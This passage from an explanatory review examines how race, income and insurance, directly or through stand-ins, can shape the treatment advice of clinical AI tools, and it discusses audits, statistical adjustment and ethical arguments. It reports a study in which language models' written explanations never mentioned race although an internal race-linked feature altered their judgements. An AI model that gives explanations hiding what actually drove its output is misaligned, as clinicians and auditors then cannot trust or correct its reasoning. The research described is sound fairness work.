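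A model can infer race without using it, so Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tested for use directly. Only 4.3% of the hospital discharge summaries in their data mentioned race, yet a single internal feature predicted whether the patient was Black, with an AUC of 0.63 in a smaller language model and 0.72 in a larger one. The feature also responded to mentions of cocaine and incarceration. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, the share of patients whom the model judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature associated with White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason.

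An intervention like this is much cruder than an ordinary note, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about clinical practice. It does show that the inferred characteristic can change a model's judgement, and that the model's own explanations are a poor way to detect this. Deleting the feature is an unreliable fix. It made invented patient stories less stereotyped but worked poorly on realistic clinical tasks, and *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that models distribute information about race across many features. Ahsan and Wallace also warn that removing everything associated with race could discard facts that matter to a patient's care.

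### Imitating past treatment

Some tools learn to predict what doctors did, on the assumption that doctors usually chose well. In the earlier example, a drug lowers everyone's chance of recovery by 5 points, and doctors gave it to 80% of insured patients and 20% of uninsured ones. A tool that recommends whatever doctors did most often would recommend the drug to every insured patient and to no uninsured patient.

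Deleting insurance would not help much if the tool still had neighbourhood as an input. In the earlier example, 80% of the insured and 20% of the uninsured lived in the richer of two neighbourhoods. If neighbourhood had no effect of its own on prescribing, 68% of patients in the richer neighbourhood would have received the drug, compared with 32% in the poorer one. The tool would therefore recommend the drug to everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. As a result, 80% of the insured and 20% of the uninsured would be recommended the drug, which is the original gap.

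Adam and colleagues used real patient notes to simulate how a model imitates biased treatment decisions. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients, randomly assigned half of them to need a treatment, and invented treatment decisions that favoured White patients. They then trained a model to predict these decisions from the patient's need for treatment and the notes, with the words for race removed. When Black patients were treated 10 percentage points less often than White patients, the model recommended treatment to them 3 points less often. When the treatment gap was 30 points, the gap in recommendations was nearly 10. The researchers suggest that the gaps shrank because race can be inferred only imperfectly from the notes. Insurance can also be inferred only imperfectly from neighbourhood, but in that case the 50% cut-off turned a moderate difference in past treatment into completely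 different advice.

Developers can close this route only by changing what the tool learns. A tool that estimates treatment effects does not take a past prescription as evidence that the drug was the right choice. It must still adjust for insurance, because otherwise the unequal prescribing would confound its estimates.

### Outcomes measured unequally

A tool can adjust for every confounder and still give bad advice if the recorded outcome means different things for different patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard example. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to select the patients with the greatest health needs for programmes that offered extra help with complex illnesses, but its developers had trained it to predict health costs. Black patients had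 less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill White patients, and they were sicker than White patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race as an input, so deleting race could not have solved the problem. Its other inputs were enough to predict lower costs for many Black patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, their measure of the bias fell by 84%.

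That algorithm was a risk score. Tools that estimate treatment effects are partly protected from errors in the recorded outcome, because an error that is the same size with and without treatment cancels out when one outcome is subtracted from the other. A proportional error, however, changes the estimated effect by the same proportion. Suppose a drug reduces readmissions from 30% to 20% for all patients, but a hospital records about 90% of readmissions among insured patients and only 50% among uninsured patients, who more often go elsewhere. In the hospital's records, the drug reduces readmissions from 27% to 18% for the insured and from 15% to 10% for the uninsured. If side effects make the drug worthwhile only when it prevents at least 6 readmissions per 100 patients, the tool will recommend it only for insured patients.

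Replacing insurance with neighbourhood gives an apparent benefit of 8.2 points in the richer neighbourhood and 5.8 in the poorer one, so the tool would still withhold the drug from most uninsured patients. A randomized trial that took its outcomes from the same records would produce the same error.

### Changing only the label

Researchers usually test for influence by changing only the race or income label in a patient's data and comparing the advice. Earlier studies used a similar method, sending employers matching job applications under different names. For insurance, the test compares π(x, insured) with π(x, uninsured), where π is the treatment rule and x is the patient's other data.

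Changing only the label is a good test of whether the label itself affects the advice. The test misses stand-ins such as neighbourhood, because they stay fixed when the label changes. The tool that imitated doctors by neighbourhood would pass because it has no insurance field to change, yet it recommends the drug to four times as many insured patients as uninsured ones. The test can miss unequally measured outcomes in the same way.

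Researchers can also change the stand-ins, as Zhang did. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) applies this approach to ten models that assess how urgently children need care, changing one fact at a time, such as how the child arrived or how crowded the department was. But researchers have to think of each stand-in beforehand, and changing one at a time may miss the combined effect of several.

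Counterfactual fairness, a stricter standard that Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and colleagues proposed in 2017, involves changing the sensitive variable together with everything it affects. If having insurance would have led to an earlier diagnosis, the imagined insured patient gets the earlier diagnosis too. This method can detect proxies that the sensitive variable causes, but it requires a causal model of how insurance affects every input, and nobody can fully verify such a model.

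The label-swap test can also produce false alarms. A tool that changes its advice when the label "homeless" appears may be responding to something medically relevant, since a patient without a home may have nowhere to refrigerate a medicine. Random variation also causes false alarms, because language models often give different answers to the same question. Researchers therefore need to know how much the advice varies when the label stays the same.

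Comparing the advice given to real groups of patients would detect stand-ins for the sensitive variable, but those groups may also differ in how ill they are. Adjusting for illness solves this problem only if the records measure illness equally well in each group, and the cost-based algorithm shows how easily this assumption can fail.

### Audits of language models

When a language model reads free text, developers cannot remove race or insurance by deleting a column. They can search for and remove words that state a patient's race, but the clues that Adam and colleagues found would remain. Most audits of these models have tested the effect of swapping explicit labels.

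In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025), Mahmud Omar, Shelly Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with identical clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, reports in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with a high-income label and more often advised no further testing for patients with a low-income label.

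Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated, though this may partly reflect that they recommend too many assessments in general. The researchers also compared each model's answer to a labelled case with its answer to the same case without the label, which better isolates the label's effect.

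Insurance labels can also influence advice. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* evaluated three Chinese language models and found that one, Qwen, suggested higher transfer rates for uninsured patients.

Some developers now use teams of language models, hoping that discussion will correct individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also corrects racial differences. They wrote versions of each of 120 real emergency cases, changing only the word for race, such as "Black" or "White". Five copies of a model each chose an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Over two rounds, each copy saw some or all of the others' answers and could revise its own. A final call to the model then produced the team's decision. The researchers repeated this for five models and four patterns of communication.

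In all 20 combinations, the Black version of a patient received more urgent triage on average. The largest average gap was 0.069 of a triage level, for Mistral when every copy saw all the others' answers. In that setup, the two versions received different levels in 45 of about 360 comparisons. The Black version received more urgent triage in 35 of these, and the White version in 10. The table gives the average gaps for all five models in this setup, with negative numbers meaning more urgent triage for the Black version.

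| Model | First answers | Team decision | Team decision, race hidden at the last step | Team decision, all copies told to set stereotypes aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.044 | −0.047 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| Mistral | −0.058 | −0.069 | −0.072 | −0.050 |
| MedGemma | −0.042 | −0.053 | −0.056 | −0.047 |
| Phi-4 | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.078 |
| Llama | −0.061 | −0.039 | −0.039 | −0.075 |

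Hiding race at the last step had almost no effect because the copies had already assigned different urgency levels to the two versions, and those levels were in effect stand-ins for race. Telling every copy to set stereotypes aside widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Removing the word for race before any copy received the case eliminated the gap, because the two versions were then identical, and barely changed accuracy. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each copy a different racial version of the same patient, and report that this reduced the gap by 67% to 94% when every copy received all the others' answers. However, those percentages describe the disagreement left between copies within a team. The team's decision cannot depend on the patient's stated race under this method either, since every patient is presented in the same set of versions. Deletion is simpler and works just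 as well for an explicit label. Wang's method might help when only stand-ins for race remain, but the experiment did not test this because it changed only the label.

The direction of the gap is surprising if the models were simply imitating past triage. Zhang cites a study of more than five million emergency visits that found a gap in the opposite direction, with Black men 41% more likely than White women to receive too low a priority, although this comparison mixes race with sex. The models may have picked up the association from other writing about race and health, or from later training meant to make them fairer. Wang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they argue that the gap is harmful in either direction because emergency departments have limited capacity and giving one patient priority can delay another.

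*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) audited dental advice from three commercial models. Each model assessed 705 X-rays under 12 conditions (five racial or ethnic labels for each sex, plus two controls), for a total of 25,380 assessments. The patient's age, symptoms and private dental insurance were always the same. Several differences between racial groups were statistically significant, but all shifts on ordered scales were smaller than 6% of one category. The largest, a slightly worse prognosis for Black patients from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 0.055 on a five-point scale.

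Samples this large can make trivial differences statistically significant. Saravi and colleagues also did not check whether the advice was correct, so they describe their results as sensitivity to demographic cues, not as clinical bias. Still, the largest dental shift is not much smaller than the largest gap in the triage study. An average shift of 0.05 could mean that one patient in twenty moves a whole category, which is likely to matter more in an emergency department than in a dental prognosis.

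The choice of model mattered far more than the demographic label. Without demographic information, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 diagnosed an impacted tooth in about 85% of the images, while Claude did so in 2.6%. Of the two controls, one left out the race and sex fields, and the other included them with the entry "Not stated". This difference alone changed GPT-5.4's stated confidence for 369 of the 705 images, so a developer who blanks a sensitive field but leaves its heading may still alter the output.

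### Advice based on a patient's own description

Free text causes a further problem for tools that estimate treatment effects. A developer might train a tool on full hospital records, then deploy it as a chatbot that sees only what patients write about themselves. When a patient's description contains only some of the confounders in the training data, the result is a form of runtime confounding, which Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) study in *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*.

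One tempting approach is to train the tool on descriptions alone, by comparing treated and untreated patients who described themselves similarly. This gives biased estimates if the descriptions leave out a confounder. Let W be the description, and let f₁(X) and f₀(X) be the expected outcomes with and without treatment for a patient with full record X. The bias for patients with description w is

(E[f₁(X) | T = 1, W = w] − E[f₁(X) | W = w]) − (E[f₀(X) | T = 0, W = w] − E[f₀(X) | W = w])

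The first bracket compares treated patients with everyone who gave that description, as if all of them had been treated. The second compares untreated patients with the same full group, as if none of them had been treated. In the example of the harmful drug, if no description mentions insurance, the brackets are 69 − 60 = 9 and 56 − 65 = −9. The bias is 18 points, the same as when the analyst had no insurance data.

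The correct quantity is E[τ(X) | W = w], which is the average treatment effect, calculated from full records, among patients who would give that description. In the example it is minus 5. To estimate it, Ma and colleagues developed a method called text confounding adjustment, or TCA:

1. Use the full records to estimate f₁, f₀ and the propensity score e. Then calculate this number for each past patient:

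   f₁(X) − f₀(X) + (T / e(X)) × (Y − f₁(X)) − ((1 − T) / (1 − e(X))) × (Y − f₀(X))

The number from the first step is a very noisy estimate of one patient's treatment effect, but the average of these estimates is correct if either the outcome models or the propensity score is correct. A language model then turns each record into a description that the patient might have given. For example, a high heart rate could become "My heart is racing". Another model learns to predict the estimate from the description alone.

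The deployed chatbot needs only the model from the last step. The full records, including insurance if they contain it, are used only for adjustment, before the chatbot is deployed.

Ma and colleagues tested TCA on data from a stroke trial with 19,435 patients and an intensive-care database with 38,597. They simulated outcomes so they would know the true treatment effects. On the stroke data, TCA's error was 0.116, compared with 0.192 for the best method trained on descriptions alone. On the intensive-care data, the errors were 0.179 and 0.274. TCA also did better with other styles of description and with an older language model.

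However, a language model wrote all the descriptions in these tests. Real patients may forget symptoms or describe them differently, and the estimates would be less accurate if real descriptions differed systematically from the generated ones. The researchers found similar errors for men and women and for younger and older patients, but did not report results by race or income. TCA also does not keep sensitive variables out of the advice. A patient's wording may reveal education or income, and the final model can use these clues if they help predict the treatment effect.

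## Which influences on treatment advice are justified

Few people object when a tool recommends a lower dose because a patient has weak kidneys, but many would object if it did so because of the patient's income. A developer can measure both influences, but needs an ethical argument to explain why only one of them is acceptable.

### Allowed decision factors

An allowed decision factor is a variable that may properly change the advice a patient gets about a decision. A tool's decision factors are the inputs its developers chose, so calling one "allowed" adds a moral judgement, which can differ from one decision to the next. For example, homelessness is a good reason for arranging different follow-up care after a heart attack, but not for ordering fewer tests to detect one.

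Whether a variable should influence treatment advice also depends on why it is informative. If insurance should not affect the choice between two drugs, developers should not use neighbourhood as a proxy for it. Neighbourhood might still be a justified influence for other reasons, for example if a patient's asthma gets worse beside a busy road.

The usual argument for keeping sensitive variables out of treatment advice has two premises:

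1. Advice should depend only on what bears on this patient's benefit and wishes.
2. Race, income and insurance do not bear on these in the right way.

If both are true, the three variables should not influence the advice. The phrase "in the right way" is important because all three variables often help predict how patients will fare.

### Whose benefit and which wishes

Both sides of the debate largely accept the first premise. In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) argue for using race, but they also start from a clinician who mainly wants to do the best for each patient. They assume that one patient's care does not affect anyone else. This is reasonable for most non-infectious diseases, as long as there is enough treatment for everyone. It fails for transplant organs, because a kidney given to one patient is unavailable to others.

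A variable that is acceptable in a tool for helping patients choose a treatment can be objectionable in one for helping hospitals ration care. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (Bak, Hartman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of stroke. Quality of life after a stroke is much lower in poor neighbourhoods, so adding the postcode to a model might make its predictions more accurate. A hospital could use those predictions to direct more care to poor neighbourhoods, or to decide that stroke treatment there is not worth the cost. Bak and colleagues object to the second use because it would further disadvantage people whose poor prospects probably come from things outside their control, such as housing. The model is equally accurate in both uses, so its accuracy is not enough to decide whether postcode should be allowed.

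The premise also covers patients' wishes, and some patients care about other people's treatment as well as their own. Manski and colleagues describe a patient with "strong disparity aversion", who would rather she and another patient both get the worse of two treatments than be the only one to get the better treatment. They suspect that this kind of preference motivates some calls to remove race from clinical formulas. Manski (2025) adds in *What is the general Welfare?* that researchers know little about how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities.

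In an ordinary choice between two available drugs, the first premise survives these complications. The second is much more controversial.

### How withholding information can harm patients

Until recently, most experts thought clinicians should use every characteristic that helps predict a patient's risk. *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (Manski, 2021) defended this view and concluded that leaving out race would harm patients of all races. Manski's later paper with Mullahy and Venkataramani gives a fuller proof.

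An invented example shows how the proof works. Treatment gives a patient who has a certain disease 9 units of health, while side effects take away 1 unit from a treated patient who does not have it, so treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 10%. Among patients with the same symptoms, the probability is 6% for White patients, who make up 80% of the total, and 16% for Black patients, who make up the other 20%. A doctor who knows only the symptoms sees a probability of 8% and treats nobody. A doctor who also knows the patients' race treats the Black patients, who gain 0.6 units each on average, and still does not treat the White patients.

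More generally, let a and b be the average health of patients in one group under treatments A and B, and let E be an average over the groups. Then

E[max(a, b)] ≥ max(E[a], E[b])

The left side is the result of choosing the better treatment for each group, and the right side is the result of choosing one treatment for everybody. Choosing separately cannot do worse, because the doctor can still choose the same treatment for every group. The gain per patient, averaged over all patients, is the share whose treatment changes multiplied by the average gain among them. In the example, this is 20% of 0.6, or 0.12 units.

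The claim about "patients of all races" needs qualifying, because for any one set of symptoms, only patients whose treatment changes are better off, although nobody is worse off. If everyone with the same symptoms gets the same treatment, the people who lose most will often belong to a minority, because the average risk across all patients is closer to the majority's. A rule meant to protect Black patients could therefore leave them untreated.

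Treating everyone alike can also widen the gap in health. Manski and colleagues imagine a drug that works best at a dose of 4 for Black patients and 2 for White patients. At dose t, Black patients' health is 8 − (t − 4)² and White patients' health is 10 − (t − 2)².

| Dose | Health of Black patients | Health of White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 6 | −14 |
| Best dose for each group | 8 | 10 | −2 |
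| 2 for everyone | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| 2.4 for everyone (average of the best doses, if 80% of patients are White) | 5.4 | 9.8 | −4.4 |
| 3.5 for everyone | 7.75 | 7.75 | 0 |
| 4 for everyone | 8 | 6 | +2 |

Giving everyone the dose that suits White patients triples the gap. A dose of 3.5 for everyone eliminates the gap but leaves both groups less healthy than their own best doses would.

The proof assumes that the doctor knows the correct probabilities for each group and that the recorded outcome measures health itself. The algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness violated the second assumption. Manski and colleagues accept that doctors may judge pain and heart risk less accurately in Black patients. They would improve doctors' knowledge, and they see no reason to discard information.

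Their argument needs adjusting before it applies to a tool that estimates treatment effects. Manski dismisses the objections that race is a social category and has no proven causal link to disease, because predicting risk requires only an association. But race or insurance improves a treatment tool's advice only if the benefit of treatment varies with it, as it does when one group has a higher risk of a treatable disease. In the earlier example of a drug that harmed everyone equally, withholding insurance status from the deployed tool would not make its advice worse for patients.

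Even when the benefit of treatment varies by race, leaving race out of a risk model may do little harm. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues compared models with and without race for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*. Removing race made the predictions substantially wrong for some groups, but at least 95% of people would have received the same advice. Those whose advice changed mostly had risks near the treatment threshold, where treating and not treating are about equally good. If the benefit of treating one patient who needs it counts as 1, the cardiovascular model without race provided a benefit of 388 per 10,000 people, and including race added about 2.

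The losses were larger when statins were rationed. If only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12% could get them, using race would add about 80 per 10,000 among Black patients. Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race were accurate and that appropriate treatment benefits every group equally. They note that using race could be more valuable if some groups benefit more than others, which is when it would matter for a treatment tool.

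### Crude categories, past injustice and trust

Critics of Manski's position reply that race is unlike other variables. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* objects that most racial categories are too broad and do not account for people of mixed background. *Bias in medical AI* adds that race is not a reliable proxy for genetic differences. In a 2022 commentary, the health economist Andrew Briggs found it hard to deny that the best decisions use every informative variable, but he argued that race stands in for many other variables, more often social than biological.

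The proof can hold even if race is a crude category, since a rough clue can still improve decisions on average. A problem arises, however, if the category means something different in the records than in the clinic. If past patients described their own race but a doctor judges it by appearance, the estimate for Black patients may not apply to someone the doctor considers Black. Manski and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover such mismatches. In The EduLedger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*, Manski and Mullahy say race is needed only until researchers can better measure what it stands in for, such as exposure to pollution.

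A more serious reply is that the records contain the results of past injustice. Suppose a drug works well only with monthly blood tests. Insured patients got the tests, and the drug raised their chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. Uninsured patients missed most of the tests and gained only 2 points. A second drug needs no tests and adds 4 points for everyone. A tool that takes insurance as an input will recommend the second drug to uninsured patients, which is the right advice for someone who will miss the tests. However, that patient would do better on the first drug if the hospital paid for the tests, and a recommendation that only names a drug leaves this option out.

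Manski and colleagues anticipate the general worry by adding an earlier period to their model, when society can act to prevent disadvantage. They argue that once the patient is in the consulting room, the doctor should choose the best treatment given whatever has already happened, and can campaign for change elsewhere. This is a good answer when the doctor cannot alter the patient's circumstances. In the example, however, the hospital can alter them, and following the tool's advice would make the difference harder to correct, because if uninsured patients stop getting the first drug, nobody will be able to learn from later records how well it works for them with proper testing.

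Another reply concerns trust. David Jones, a co-author of a 2020 critique of race in clinical formulas, told The EduLedger that doctors' use of race sets a "pernicious precedent" by encouraging people to think that race is real. Patients may also take offence. Manski fairly lists this among the objections with little evidence, but his own argument also depends on whether patients trust the advice, because a patient who distrusts and ignores it gains nothing from its accuracy.

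Manski and colleagues ask whether fully informed patients would choose to join a health system that uses race in its predictions or an otherwise identical one that does not. Researchers could usefully ask patients this question.

### Different arguments for race, income and insurance

Race is often a poor substitute for something a doctor can ask about or test. An American calculator for donated kidneys predicted a higher risk of failure for kidneys from Black donors, which made fewer of those kidneys eligible for use. Later research suggested that genetic factors might explain the difference, and *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* recommends using such factors directly. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, want clinical tools to account for social and environmental causes of illness instead of treating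 race as a proxy for biology.

Replacing race does not necessarily make the advice worse. The developers of a calculator for urinary infections in young children replaced race with the duration of the fever and any history of infection. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) found that this changed the advice for many children but barely changed the average expected benefit. The objection from Manski and colleagues is strongest when no better variable is available and patients of different races differ in how much they benefit even when their other recorded characteristics are the same.

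Income affects what patients can afford, and many patients want their doctor to consider this. But patients who want advice that takes account of cost don't necessarily want to be offered less. Some patients on low incomes would borrow money for the better drug, and some rich patients would prefer the cheap one. A doctor can learn this by asking, so a patient's low income justifies raising the subject of cost, but not assuming which treatment the patient would choose.

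Income may also predict how much a treatment helps, for example because poorer patients recover in worse housing. Advice based on this could be sound for a particular patient, but it could also direct better treatment to people who are already better off. The stroke example shows why the developer must know how the hospital will use the prediction.

Insurance affects which treatments a patient can get and at what price, so a doctor can hardly ignore it. Manski and colleagues describe a hospital patient with type 1 diabetes whose doctor wants to prescribe a modern insulin regimen. The insurer refuses to pay for it but will cover an older type of insulin. The doctor correctly sends the patient home with the older insulin, because the patient can afford it and is therefore more likely to keep taking it.

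In this case, the doctor first decided what was medically best, then tried to get it, and turned to the older insulin only after the insurer refused. If a tool had factored in the patient's insurance and recommended the older insulin from the start, the doctor might never have asked for the better one. A tool could avoid this by making its medical recommendation without considering insurance and showing the cost and coverage of each option separately. The patient could then see what they would give up by choosing the cheaper option, and the hospital could look for help with the cost.

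### Allowability in research on health disparities

Researchers who measure racial disparities face a similar choice of variables. They call a variable "allowable" if they think differences in it can fairly account for differences between groups. They adjust only for allowable variables, so the measured disparity still includes any unfairness that comes through the others.

*Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a trial that aimed to reduce disparities in blood-pressure control. It treats age and gender as allowable. Black participants are often younger than White participants, and younger adults control their blood pressure more easily, so comparing people of different ages could hide the obstacles that Black patients face. The paper treats socioeconomic status as non-allowable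 because it is a main cause of those obstacles, and adjusting for it would make the racial disparity look smaller than it is.

Jackson and colleagues used socioeconomic status, a non-allowable variable, to correct for chance differences between the two trial arms, but kept it out of their definition of disparity. A treatment tool can handle insurance similarly, by including it in the adjustment set but not among the decision factors.

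Which influences are allowable depends on the question being studied. For a study of doctors' decisions, Jackson and colleagues consider clinical need allowable. In their invented example, doctors increase medication 8 points more often for Black patients than for White patients because more of the Black patients have uncontrolled blood pressure. The difference disappears among patients whose blood pressure is equally well controlled, so the disparity is in clinical need rather than in how doctors respond to it.

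Ross, Inose and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity*, say that choosing allowable variables "reflects a value judgment", and they report results under two choices. They studied 1,748 people in trials of treatment for opioid addiction, where doctors could adjust the dose. With only age and sex as allowable variables, Black patients received 16.7 mg less methadone a day than White patients in the fourth week. When the researchers also adjusted for withdrawal symptoms, drug use and other illnesses, the gap was 13.8 mg. Both estimates are imprecise because only 46 Black patients received methadone, and the second is compatible with a gap of about 2 to 25 mg.

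Withdrawal symptoms show why both adjusted and unadjusted analyses are useful. Black patients had milder symptoms when they joined the trials, and a doctor may reasonably consider symptom severity when setting a dose. But if the difference arose from unequal access to the trials, adjusting for it would hide part of the overall disparity.

The choice of what to adjust for can matter far more than it did there. In the study of COVID-19 prescriptions, a gap between Black and White patients remained after adjusting for clinical differences, and adjusting for insurance, the clinic and other circumstances of the visit then removed most of it. Statistical methods can estimate the gap before or after that second adjustment, but choosing which to use requires a judgment about which influences on treatment are fair. Someone who considers it unfair that a patient's treatment depends on the local clinic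 should look at the gap before the second adjustment.

### Six questions about a disputed variable

Manski and colleagues would use any variable that makes predictions more accurate. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Context is all you need*, want a reason for the association first. Some of them worked on the Mount Sinai audit of nine language models. They now argue that a difference in advice does not by itself prove unjustified bias, and they propose six questions for deciding whether a variable may influence a particular recommendation:

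1. Can anyone name a mechanism, such as physiology, exposure or a practical need, by which the variable affects this outcome?
2. Would the association persist if discriminatory care and unsupported assumptions about the group disappeared?
3. Does a more direct variable, such as a laboratory result, carry the same information?
4. If the mechanism works through a finding in the individual patient, has someone obtained that finding?
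5. Does a current guideline or a citable epidemiological estimate support the difference in advice?
6. Does using the variable expand care or restrict it, and what harm would a mistake do in each direction?

A panel that includes clinicians and experts in causal inference would answer the first three questions, and medical specialty societies would be responsible for the fifth. The fourth and sixth would require patient representatives. The answers do not add up to a score. If they conflict, the tool should show the clinician how the variable affected the advice, without acting on that influence.

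Gorenshtein and colleagues discuss three cases that illustrate the six questions, but they do not answer every question for each case. The table extends their reasoning to the rest.

| Question | Race prompts a test for sickle cell disease | Race raises the threshold for treating pain | Homelessness prompts psychiatric admission for chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanism | Inherited haemoglobin S | None | None that explains this patient's pain |
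| 2. Persists without discrimination | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| 3. More direct variable | Reported ancestry, family history, blood test | The patient's report of pain | Psychiatric assessment, heart tests |
| 4. Individual finding | The test will supply it | The doctor has it but discounts it | Missing |
| 5. Guideline or estimate | Prevalence estimates | None, only past practice | None for this presentation |
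| 6. Effect on care | Adds a test | Withholds pain relief | May delay treatment for a heart attack |

In the sickle-cell case, a tool may use race to suggest a test, because the inherited trait is more common in Black patients, but it must not use race in place of the test result. A doctor who knows the patient's family history or test result no longer needs race. Developers would also have to make sure that the tool did not overlook the disease in other patients.

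The pain case is much easier to judge. Black patients receive less pain relief partly because of documented false beliefs among clinicians. A model trained on past prescriptions could learn this pattern as readily as it learns the link between race and sickle cell disease, since both appear in the records as associations with race. But only the sickle cell link would remain if the discrimination ended.

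The second question is less decisive for the homeless patient because mental illness can contribute to homelessness, so some association between them might persist in a fairer world. The fourth question is decisive, because a higher rate of mental illness among homeless people is not a psychiatric finding in this patient. The tool may still use housing status when it helps plan the patient's discharge.

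For income and insurance, Gorenshtein and colleagues accept a tool that prompts a conversation about the cost of medicines, but not one that orders fewer tests for an uninsured patient.

The paper reports no experiments and presents its claims as propositions, not findings. It gives no evidence that two panels would agree on the answers, or that patients would do better if panels used the questions. The second question will probably cause the most disagreement, because it concerns a world nobody has observed. The drug that needs monthly blood tests is a hard case. It helps uninsured patients less because of unequal care, which counts against using insurance, but a patient who cannot get the tests would be better off with the other drug today. Asking directly whether the patient can get the tests, as the third question suggests, resolves most of this conflict.

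The method also requires knowing which variables influenced the advice. Gorenshtein and colleagues propose having the model list them, but recognise that the list may be incomplete or made up afterwards, so they want independent checks. This caution seems justified, since none of the explanations that Ahsan and Wallace examined gave race as a reason.

### Tools that decide and tools that inform

If a doctor makes the final decision, it may seem better to provide all the information and let the doctor judge. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, defend a version of this view. They say a model has direct power when its output determines what happens, and indirect power when it informs a person who decides. They write mainly about government programmes but think much of their analysis applies to other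 organisations, including healthcare providers.

A programme may help a linguistic minority less than it helps the majority. A model with direct power over eligibility might then exclude the minority, and Rehill and Biddle accept that developers may need to correct such a model for fairness. When a model has only indirect power, an official sees the estimate and can find out why the programme is failing the minority, perhaps because nobody offers it in their language, and fix it. Adjusting the model to show equal benefits would hide the problem from the official. Rehill and Biddle conclude that a model with indirect power should describe the effects as accurately as possible, and that the person using it should make the value judgement.

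They also warn against treating a small benefit as evidence that someone deserves less. In a cash-transfer programme in Niger, very poor people did better when paid by phone instead of in cash. People in areas without reliable phone coverage would gain less from phone payments, but this is hardly a reason to exclude them.

The argument depends on a person actually making the judgement. In government, several stages of analysis and consultation should separate an evaluation from a decision, but a doctor may have only a few minutes between seeing a recommendation and writing a prescription. If the doctor accepts nearly every recommendation, the tool determines treatment in practice, even if the doctor is officially in charge. Rehill and Biddle agree that fairness corrections become useful when people defer to a tool this much.

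Rehill and Biddle discuss automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, often without understanding how it works. Earlier research documented this bias for prediction tools. Rehill and Biddle acknowledge that there is no evidence either way on whether estimates of treatment effects cause the harm they fear, so how often doctors would defer to a treatment tool is unknown. Until someone measures this, developers would be unwise to rely on doctors to remove an unjustified influence from the advice.

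Even an attentive doctor could struggle to use the full information. Suppose the screen shows that a drug adds 10 points for insured patients and 2 for uninsured patients. The doctor cannot tell from these numbers whether uninsured patients missed their blood tests, the hospital recorded their outcomes badly, or the analysis left out a confounder, and each would need a different response. The hospital's analysts have more time and data to find out.

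Rehill and Biddle's argument is therefore more convincing for reports to hospital managers than for advice during a consultation. Managers should see how benefits differ by race, income and insurance, because they can pay for tests or improve follow-up. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* similarly suggests that race may be more suitable for checking a model's fairness than for making its predictions. The recommendation for an individual patient can use fewer variables, because a separate statistical step can still adjust for confounding.

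Gorenshtein and colleagues propose showing disputed influences to the doctor, which could work for a small number of difficult cases. They recognise that doctors may give a flagged suggestion too much weight even when it is wrong, and would keep a record of what the tool showed for auditors to check. If warnings accompanied every recommendation, doctors would probably stop reading them.

The way a tool presents options can affect decisions even if it recommends none of them. Bak and colleagues discuss slow-growing prostate cancers, for which monitoring without immediate treatment is often a good option. People tend to divide their attention equally among the options they see, so monitoring gets little of it when listed alongside several treatments. Bak and colleagues suggest that the tool could first present a choice between monitoring and treatment, then compare the treatments. A screen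 that shows prices before benefits could also steer poorer patients towards cheaper drugs, even if the tool doesn't use their income.

Doctors can contribute most where the tool lacks information about the patient. They can ask whether a patient is able to attend blood tests, which side effects the patient most wants to avoid and whether the price is a problem. Bak and colleagues note that patients often find it hard to say what they value and may need several conversations. These answers can justify changing the treatment, and because they come from the patient, nobody has to guess them from race, income or insurance.

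## Restricting the tool to allowed decision factors

A developer can adjust for insurance without making it an input to the tool by estimating the treatment effect in two stages. The first stage uses every confounder, including insurance, to make treated and untreated past patients comparable. The second stage models how the estimated effect varies with the allowed decision factors alone. The hospital deploys only this second model, so doctors never enter a patient's insurance status.

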